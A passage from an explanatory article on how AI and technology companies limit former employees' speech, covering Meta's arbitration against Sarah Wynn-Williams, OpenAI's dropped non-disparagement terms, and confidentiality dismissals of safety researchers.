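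A suit like this also makes an employee's allegations public, which a company can usually prevent if he has agreed to arbitration. But suing is a hard way to win the freedom to speak, because he had to lose his job first and may wait years for a result.

### A clause that Meta did enforce

Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams is the clearest recent example of a technology company enforcing a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025, eight years after she left the company, an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting her memoir. She was not an AI researcher, but Meta is also a large AI developer, and former members of its AI teams who have signed a similar clause now know that the company is prepared to enforce it.

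Meta says it paid Wynn-Williams $780,000, which makes its contract much stronger than OpenAI's old exit agreement. A court that would refuse to let a company make employees stay silent to keep their own equity might well uphold an agreement in which a senior executive accepted a large sum, unless Wynn-Williams can show that she signed under duress.

The order restrained her, but her publisher had signed no agreement with Meta and went on selling *Careless People*. The book became a bestseller, helped by the news that Meta was trying to suppress it. This precedent is discouraging for a company that mainly wants a story to go away, but it is more frightening than encouraging for a former employee, because Meta is claiming $50,000 per breach from the author and not from the publisher.

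Her agreement also falls outside the later reforms. California's SB 331 limits separation agreements signed from January 2022 onwards, and she signed hers in 2017. Google's staff have a similar problem, because the new terms apply only to new hires. A lifelong promise still binds the person who signed it after the company changes its policy, so anyone who signed one years ago has to rely on the company's goodwill or go to court.

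### Has the pressure moved?

OpenAI gave up its ban on criticism in 2024 and fired researchers over confidentiality in 2026. These dates do not show that AI companies replaced one means of silencing people with another, because OpenAI was already dismissing people over alleged leaks before its exit agreement became public. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his dismissal. Apart from METR's role, the dispute closely resembles the one over Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

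Bans on criticism also did not disappear after OpenAI dropped its own. Liguori's contract dates from 2023, and Meta won its order against Wynn-Williams ten months after Altman's apology. Trade secret suits do not fit the theory well either. xAI sued a former engineer in 2025, but it accused him of taking confidential files about Grok when he had accepted a job at OpenAI. That is an ordinary dispute between competitors, and none of the critics discussed here is known to have faced such a suit.

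The disputes look mostly unrelated. They involve four companies and two countries, and the complaints range from military contracts to chatbot bias. Nothing suggests that any of the companies changed tactics because of what happened to OpenAI. It is also hard to tell whether confidentiality dismissals have become more common, because nobody publishes a count. Newspapers cover safety staff at AI companies far more than they did in 2023, so more cases would come to light even if the number of dismissals had stayed the same.

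Since 2024, bans on criticism have become harder to defend once people know about them. OpenAI withdrew its clause six days after the first article, and Google promised not to enforce its own about two weeks after Liguori resigned. Neither company had much to say in favour of a lifelong ban on opinions. Confidentiality rules are much easier to defend, because nearly everyone agrees that an AI company must keep some secrets. These rules now play a larger part in determining what critics can say, even if no company planned it.

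Firings like Korbak's are harder for outsiders to examine than exit agreements. Kelsey Piper could publish OpenAI's exit papers and let readers judge the terms. To assess whether OpenAI was right to fire Korbak, a reporter would need the messages he sent to METR, and anyone who handed them over could be accused of the same offence as Korbak.
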